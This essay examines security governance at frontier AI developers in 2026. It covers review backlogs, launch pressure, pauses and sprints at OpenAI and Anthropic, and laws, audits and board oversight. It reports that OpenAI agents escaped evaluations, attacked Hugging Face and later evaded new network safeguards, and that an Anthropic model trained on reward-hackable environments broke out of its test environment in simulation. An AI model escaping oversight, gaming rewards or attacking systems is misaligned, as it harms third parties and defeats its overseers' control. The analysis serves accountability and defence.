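A reviewer may open every change and still not understand it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks are anecdotal, but Anthropic's own measure of automation is consistent with them. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a human supervises and approves the result. This definition doesn't require the human to understand how the result works.

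Heavy use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, using AI to learn a new programming library made developers worse at reading code, finding bugs and understanding the ideas behind the library, and did not make them significantly faster on average. Experienced reviewers may lose less than beginners, but every company eventually needs new reviewers.

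As an alternative to reading everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would stop developing that work, and hold any release that relied on it, until they could. A unit that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything.

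A few audits would catch a widespread problem quite reliably. If a team understands only 70% of what it produces, five random audits have an 83% chance of finding at least one piece of work that the team can't explain. Audits are much less likely to find a single dangerous change among thousands, so they would support code review rather than replace it. They would also take time from people who are already busy.

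### Pressure to ship

Reviews and tests usually come near the end of a project, so delays in earlier stages reduce the time left for them. Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of training and four weeks of testing before a launch. If training takes twelve weeks and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have two weeks left, half the planned time, even though nobody decided to cut testing.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article in DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. Two employees also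 told the newspaper that managers had dismissed other questions about testing or acted on them too slowly.

The Times reporters saw some of the messages, which makes this better evidence than recollections alone. The warning also concerned a safeguard that turned out to matter, since OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations from which its agents escaped. But outsiders can't read the full exchange, and the executives may have had reasons that the employees didn't know or accept. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

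Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company is committed to safety, takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said that OpenAI recognises "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices, and that it had slowed some AI development.

Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote that AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security, added in the same post, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied to that account that it invests heavily in security. DePue's claim is about motives across the industry, which one former employee can't establish. The emails are more useful because they concern a particular decision in which executives had a warning and a deadline.

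Employees told DT Next that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. If so, a dispute over whether to put a launch date ahead of a safeguard might never reach Altman unless Brockman or Stuckey raises it with him.

### When speed improves security

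Some kinds of speed, such as faster repair of security flaws, make a company safer. The number of flaws open at any time equals the number that arrive each week multiplied by the average number of weeks each stays open. A company that introduces ten flaws a week and takes six weeks to fix each one has about 60 open. If AI doubles the number of new flaws but cuts the repair time to one week, the total falls to 20. If the repair time stays at six weeks, the total rises to 120.

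The time taken to fix a flaw is counted from the day it enters the product, not the day somebody finds it, so finding flaws faster also helps. A developer that can test and deliver a new feature in an hour can deliver a security fix just as quickly, which is a good argument for a fast software pipeline. Google's annual DORA reports on software delivery measure speed partly by the time from a programmer's first edit to the change's release. He et al. point out that such measures assume humans write the code. A team could score very well on speed while delivering changes that nobody has read.

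In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argues that AI can give defenders an advantage if they act quickly. He thinks this is urgent because companies have published models whose hacking abilities are only a few months behind the best. His company, OpenAI, sells the tools he recommends. It uses its models to look for flaws in code before release, sort almost all initial security alerts and search its systems for routes an attacker might take. After the Hugging Face incident, he asked ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many were probably harmless by themselves, and a simple website is much easier to secure than an AI developer.

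OpenAI later tried the approach on a much larger target, Linux, the operating system on which many servers run. In October 2026 its AI agents searched Linux for flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours and produced 948 working attacks that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). Each working attack cost about $1,279 in computing. The agents also wrote fixes, but security researchers had to review each flaw's attack, fix and severity before reporting it to the people who maintain Linux.

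Here the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking the results. If a researcher needed four hours to review each of the 948 results, the work would take one person about two years. The maintainers would then have to accept the fixes, and every organisation that uses Linux would have to install them. Google counted 10,740 newly disclosed software flaws in August 2026, compared with 5,045 in January. More disclosures can be good, because people can fix a published flaw, but the teams that install fixes have about twice as many to deal with, and Verizon's figures suggest they were already falling behind in 2025.

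The argument for speed is therefore strong for fixes but doesn't extend to releases. A developer could install fixes every day and still give its testers an extra month with a new model. But both jobs need many of the same engineers, and a launch has a set date.

### What a pause or a sprint can achieve

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work and moved staff to security. Slowing work can shorten the queue of requests for the security team, but the effect may not last. Suppose 340 requests are waiting and managers stop all new work for two weeks. The team clears 100 requests, but the backlog returns to 340 about three weeks after work restarts. If researchers keep preparing requests during the pause and submit them all when it ends, the backlog is the same as if there had been no pause.

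A security sprint instead raises review capacity by temporarily moving staff to security. If the borrowed engineers raise the team's capacity to 150 reviews a week, the team clears the backlog of 340 requests in about five weeks. After the engineers return to their old jobs, the backlog builds up again in ten weeks. A pause or sprint has a lasting effect only if staff use the time to make a permanent change, such as reducing the number of faults in new work or the time it takes to check.

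### Anthropic's freeze and reassignments

Anthropic's first slowdown of 2026 came after development outpaced review. The company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in environments that set tasks and reward success. By spring, its staff were building these environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people could not keep up with reviewing the ones that automated checks flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in use for roughly a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them.

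During the freeze, staff also rebuilt the review process and introduced a specification that new environments must meet, which should leave fewer faults for reviewers to find. However, some reviewers continued to dismiss correct warnings.

Anthropic later tested how much damage faulty environments can do by training a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because a normal training run has a much smaller share of bad environments. Even so, a backlog that seems to affect only training quality can become a security problem.

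Also in April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It reassigned about 150 product engineers, took some researchers off training and paused most new product features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of the engineers as a new measure, but Anthropic's account places it before the July disclosures. The company therefore deserves credit for acting before any public embarrassment, but the effort overlooked evaluations, and some of the incidents during evaluations probably happened while it was under way.

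Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date because a team that is behind has to stay. Anthropic did not list the criteria in its post, so outsiders can't tell whether they covered the company's ability to keep up after the engineers left.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training with new monitoring. Some high-risk environments were still on hold, awaiting manual review. Managers were right to delay these when review capacity ran out instead of letting them through.

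### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped a wider range of work. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

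In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to more secure environments first.

OpenAI reported that the new requirements brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took. A security requirement is more effective when the teams that want to resume work have to meet it themselves.

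OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation of its test environments, remove shared services that might be vulnerable and extend its monitoring. It designed the network controls so that no single failure would let a model onto the internet. But in late September it revealed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of past activity found other unauthorised access that had gone unnoticed, DT Next reported. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models again.

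The August work therefore failed to prevent the problem it was meant to, and the unnoticed cases suggest that the monitoring had gaps too. The work may still have made escapes rarer or less harmful, but no one can tell unless OpenAI publishes how often its models tried to escape and how often they succeeded, before and after the changes.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Earlier in the year, according to the employees, management had put a launch schedule ahead of a similar warning. The September decision came while OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, so it is not yet evidence of a lasting change in priorities.

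### OpenAI's sprints

During its 2026 security sprint, OpenAI told staff that the work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the sprint involved more than 250 people from the company's security, product and research teams and covered more than 100 service areas. The sprint appears to include the August staff transfer mentioned earlier. Reuters' source said the transfer involved a quarter of the company's production engineers, while Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) reports a quarter of its product engineers, so it is uncertain which group moved.

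Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which suggests that many had stayed open because nobody had attended to them, not because they were hard to fix. AI agents then sorted the findings and identified 37% as duplicates. The agents also wrote the fixes, and OpenAI had to roll back only 0.53% of them.

Follow-up checks found that some fixes engineers had merged were not running across OpenAI's machines. An executive who counted merged fixes would have overestimated the company's security. OpenAI expanded its checks on deployed fixes in response, but did not publish how many findings were still open at the end of the sprint or how long the average repair took. Those two figures would give directors a better idea of the sprint's success than the number of people who took part.

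OpenAI wants to turn the sprint into a permanent system called a Defense Factory, in which agents continuously search for flaws and prepare fixes for human review. If it works, the system would address the weakness of temporary staffing. Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of the wider effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems, also oversees product development, according to The Indian Express. He has the authority to move engineers to security work quickly, but he will also have to decide when to return them to product teams that will want them back.

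On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, with help from Cathedral, the firm that had recently got into Anthropic's business systems. OpenAI had not published any results when Centrum.cz reported the plan. It also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to as much as $172,000 for an exceptionally serious one. Hacktron had received $6,500 for its July break-in.

Larger rewards should bring in more reports, which OpenAI staff will have to read. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, told the Times that the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

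## What laws, auditors and investors require of management

Patrick Wardle got OpenAI's attention partly because he knew people there. Regulators, auditors and shareholders have more formal ways to make a developer's leaders deal with security. Most of the new rules let the leaders decide how much security is enough, then require them to write the decision down and keep to it. The rules differ more in who checks compliance and how severe the penalties are.

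| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious security breach | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | The state's attorney general | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
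| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US securities rules | Companies that sell shares to the public | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material | Depends on the case |

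### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to give each model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, an adequate level of cybersecurity. The act does not define "adequate", but the code of practice, published in July 2025, provides the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission some other way of complying with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

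Under that chapter, a developer must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups roughly match RAND's SL3. The company decides whether the third includes foreign intelligence services, though a developer that warns its investors about state hackers would struggle to tell the Commission that it doesn't expect any.

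The company then chooses safeguards that meet the goal. The code lists some, such as a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and accepts substitutes that achieve the same end. This is stricter than the frameworks some developers had written for themselves. xAI, for example, had said its security was enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing, but had not described the safeguards behind that claim.

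The code also requires the board, or another independent body, to oversee how the company handles serious risks. Executives must take responsibility for the risks, other staff must support and monitor the work, and internal or outside reviewers must tell the overseers whether that work is adequate. The company must give all these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. In the earlier example, contractors' accounts stayed open on a server that held weights. Under the code, a regulator could ask which executive was responsible for that risk and what the reviewers had told the board about it.

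The code's section on risk culture is unusually specific for a legal document. Under it, leaders should set clear expectations, staff should be able to challenge decisions, and incentives should discourage excessive risk. One suggested sign of success is an anonymous survey in which employees report that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to. This is much better evidence than a statement of values, but the company runs the survey itself, and employees who have recently seen colleagues lose their jobs may doubt that it is anonymous.

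The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it made requests about security practices the same month. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The act applies mainly to models that reach the EU market. A research model meant only for internal use, like the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the attack on Hugging Face, may fall outside the act until the company builds a product on it.

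### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers' internal use of their models. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders, how they respond to serious incidents, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. They must review the framework every year and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

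The act sets no minimum level of security. A developer can comply by promising little and keeping that promise, but can be fined for falling short of more ambitious promises. This gives executives a reason to make the framework vague. They also face some pressure to be specific, because customers and journalists can read the framework and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

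California's reporting duty also has a large gap. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied and used a model without causing either, the developer would not have to tell California under that heading, even if it knew. Under the European code, it would have five days to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act requires a similar framework but gives the developer less time to report an incident. It also creates a permanent office to monitor the companies. This could matter more than the higher fine, because dedicated staff can notice when a developer drops a commitment from one year's framework to the next, while an attorney general who enforces all state law may look at a developer only after a scandal.

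Neither state sends anyone to check whether a company's systems match its framework. Illinois' SB 315 will add audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary. A company could say it had honoured the accord even if it picked its own auditor, limited the audit to a few well-defended systems and kept the report private. A determined director could still use the accord to push for a thorough audit, because a chief executive who has publicly agreed to an audit will find it awkward to refuse the money for a thorough one.

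### What the fines are worth

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes the company about eight minutes to earn $1 million, the maximum fine for a violation in California.

The European maximum fine is more serious, at three per cent of turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), which would make the maximum about $138 million. On Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, it would be over $1 billion.

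In the earlier budget model, the imaginary developer stood to lose $1,000 million in a theft and spent about $35 million on security. If it were also certain to be fined $1 million after a theft, its best budget would rise by about $22,000, less than the cost of one engineer for two months. If the fine were $1,000 million, the best budget would rise to about $53 million and the chance of a breach would fall from 4.5% to 3.2%.

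That overstates the effect of a fine, because no fine is certain. A regulator has to learn of the theft and then prove that the company broke the rules, and a well-defended company may not have broken them. Even the larger figure is well short of the $131 million that would have been best for society in the same example. The rules probably influence leaders more through publicity and the records they require a company to keep than through fines.

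### What a stock-market listing adds

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed earlier in 2026, and Anthropic applied to list in October. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks.

SEC rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to describe their oversight of cyber risk in every annual report. They must explain how the board oversees the risk, which committee is responsible and how that committee learns of problems. They must also identify the managers in charge, summarise their expertise and say whether they report to the board. An annual report from Anthropic would at least have to give the position of the executive responsible, which the company's published goals leave out.

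The SEC had also proposed making companies disclose whether any director was an expert in cybersecurity, but dropped the idea. Investors can therefore learn that a committee hears from the CISO every quarter, but not whether any of its members knows enough about security to question what the CISO reports.

A listed company must also report any material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly qualify. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, and if it is, report it within four business days of that decision. The US attorney general can postpone publication for reasons of national security. A theft that nobody has noticed will not be reported. Whether stolen research secrets are material is also open to argument, because a company could decide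 in good faith that a few stolen Slack conversations would not matter to investors.

The SEC can penalize companies for describing a known security problem as only a possibility. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had called its cyber risks hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in twice. The SEC also sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over their public statements about security, but a judge dismissed most of the case the next year and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025.

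### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to list its shares must first publish a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the registration statement is materially misleading, buyers of the shares can sue the directors personally, and the directors' main defence is that they investigated reasonably. Every director therefore has a strong personal reason, in the few months before listing, to ask whether the company's statements about its security are true.

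Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that hackers could reach its models and other intellectual property. It listed states and insiders among the possible attackers. It also said that someone might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data.

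Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also said its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI's contribution to its own research could take progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. This is the review backlog described earlier, presented as an investment risk.

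Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX. Anthropic may be more candid, but lawyers have good reason to add warnings, since investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. A warning that something "could" happen also reveals little about the state of the defences. Anthropic's August risk report was more useful on that point because the company admitted which attackers it could not yet stop.

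Insurers often push companies to improve their security by asking about it before agreeing to cover them. That pressure may be weak for AI developers. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may cause more damage than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Anthropic shareholders who dislike what they read won't be able to vote the leaders out. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters article, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect most of the directors. The board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in information security, so they will probably depend heavily on the company's experts.

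The arrangement protects the leaders both from investors who want faster launches and from those who want better security. A chief executive can spend an extra $100 million on defences without fearing a shareholder revolt, but whether that happens depends on the founders and the trust. thezvi thinks that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust is more like a good general governance body than one devoted to AI safety.

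Investors can still sell their shares, and some are worried. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question about misbehaving models was whether the companies could keep growing. A board that hears this concern from investors has a commercial reason to prevent incidents, at least those that would become public.

### Directors' duty of oversight

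Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated in Delaware, as are a large share of other big American businesses. Delaware's courts have held since the 1996 *Caremark* case that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors completely failed to set up a system for learning about important risks, or had such a system but consciously ignored the information it produced.

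The leading case on cybersecurity concerns SolarWinds. In 2020 it became public that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to one of the company's products, and that as many as 18,000 customers had installed the update. Pension funds that owned shares sued the directors, alleging among other things that the full board had not discussed any cybersecurity report in the roughly two years between the company's listing and the discovery of the attack.

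Judge Sam Glasscock dismissed the shareholders' claim against SolarWinds's directors in 2022, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year. SolarWinds had made two board committees responsible for cyber risk, and one had received a briefing on it. The committees may have done the job badly, but they existed, so the board had not completely failed to set up an oversight system. The shareholders also had no evidence that the directors had acted in bad faith, and they could not point to a law the directors had knowingly allowed the company to break.

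Claims like this rarely succeed. Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness, and most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Shareholders usually also have to show that the board could not fairly decide for itself whether to sue. They have to do all this before they can question witnesses, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of internal documents they can demand. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for a business risk that turned out badly.

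Successful oversight claims against directors tend to involve safety laws. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, whose listeria-contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The company made only ice cream, and food safety was its most important legal duty, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety.

A developer's directors could face a similar argument now that some security duties are law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework. If directors learned that staff were ignoring the part on protecting weights and let it continue, shareholders could accuse them of knowingly allowing a violation of law, an element missing from the SolarWinds case. No Delaware court has ruled on this. The warnings that reached OpenAI's board in 2023 would probably not have been enough to support such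 a claim, because directors are not liable for disagreeing with a memo in good faith, even if they are wrong.

The duty mainly sets a minimum level of oversight. A board that has a security committee, receives reports and records its discussions is fairly safe from a lawsuit, even if the company's security is too weak to stop spies. A successful claim would compensate the company for its own losses, but hospitals or banks attacked with a stolen model would get nothing. The duty therefore does not close the gap between the company's loss and society's.

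### Outside audits

A stronger check would look at the defences themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts examine leading developers much as accountants examine company finances. The audits would cover information security, misuse, unintended behaviour and harmful social effects such as addiction. Auditors would test the company's claims, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

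The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

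Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture as well as its technical systems, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. Because governance and culture change slowly, auditors would periodically review them in depth, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes daily. Each finding would depend on stated assumptions and lapse automatically if they stopped being true, so a company could not keep citing last year's result after rebuilding its network.

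Interviews could reveal problems that don't appear in records. An auditor who interviewed OpenAI's staff in early July 2026 might have learned that the people who investigated the June alert knew about the agents' message board, while those who handled the July outage did not.

Auditors' interviews with staff work only if staff can talk freely. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably wonder what she may tell an auditor. A developer could help by publishing the rules on this beforehand, as Anthropic did for METR, and by letting auditors choose whom to interview and keep the names confidential.

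The full report would go to the board and executives, even if the public saw only a summary. That could considerably help directors who lack security expertise, because they would no longer depend on the CISO for both the facts and the standard for judging them.

The weak point is the auditor's independence, because a firm that relies on one developer for much of its income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a body that could withdraw their accreditation. They also want new ways of paying for audits, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing. This is a reason to have someone else design the checks on auditors, though it does not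 make the proposal wrong.

### Whether rules produce security or paperwork

The most common objection to these requirements is that companies will learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. Staff who could be closing old accounts would write reports about account policy instead. Older industries offer some evidence. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health care and several other industries, and drew on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

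Researchers found that a set of rules needs four elements: an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and consequences for those that don't. Where one element was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps.

Early experience in health care supports the objection. Officials responsible for HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, initially relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When the officials began auditing a sample, they found that many organisations had done the paperwork but lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors were also allowed to certify their own security, until audits in 2019 found that some had done so without even having multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

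The best reply, from the same evidence, is that the paperwork was misleading because nobody checked it, and that checking it revealed the problem. The Defense Department now requires many contractors to have an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Checking has been harder in health care, because HIPAA covers more than a million organisations and the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose.

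US chemical security rules tried to avoid box-ticking by setting 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and letting each site choose how to meet them. A university that kept dangerous chemicals in one laboratory could control access to that building without fencing the whole campus. But officials had to judge whether each plan was good enough, and they did not update their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. AI develops so quickly that guidance for it could be out of date within months. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce the rules.

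Regulators watch nuclear plants more closely. An operator needs a licence, has to report events that could compromise security, and can expect more inspections if such events recur. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stages mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years, to test whether the guards can keep attackers from reaching their target rather than whether the plant has a well-written policy.

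Independent checks can still be poor. Some of the scanning tools used to verify the security of companies that handle payment cards failed to detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. This evidence is also all about compliance. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which rules produce the best security, because there is too little public information about how often companies covered by the rules are successfully attacked. It is reasonable to conclude that self-assessment is unreliable and that testing a company's security is better than having it fill in forms, but none of these regimes has been shown to stop a determined state.

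AI developers would be easier to supervise than hospitals in one respect, because there are so few of them. A team of 60 investigators is far too small to oversee a million health organisations, but it could spend months at every leading AI developer. The main difficulty would be finding 60 people who understand both AI research and state hackers, especially at government salaries.

Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches to AI security. The strictest is a law under which a government body inspects developers, tests their systems by attacking them, and can suspend their operations. The others are to make good security a condition of selling to the federal government, to have the industry certify itself, and to rely on voluntary cooperation. They expect the law to provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden, which could slow American developers while rivals in China face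 looser rules. Voluntary cooperation imposes no burden but helps only the companies that choose to take part.

Measured against the four elements, the American state laws have some requirements and modest penalties, but very little verification until the Illinois audits begin. The EU has larger fines and a regulator that can demand evidence, but the regulator has little experience using these powers yet. A government team that tried to steal a model's weights, with the company's consent and under careful supervision, would show directors how well the company's defenses work against a real attempt, which no framework can do. RAND recommends giving developers wider access to such government tests even if no new law is passed.
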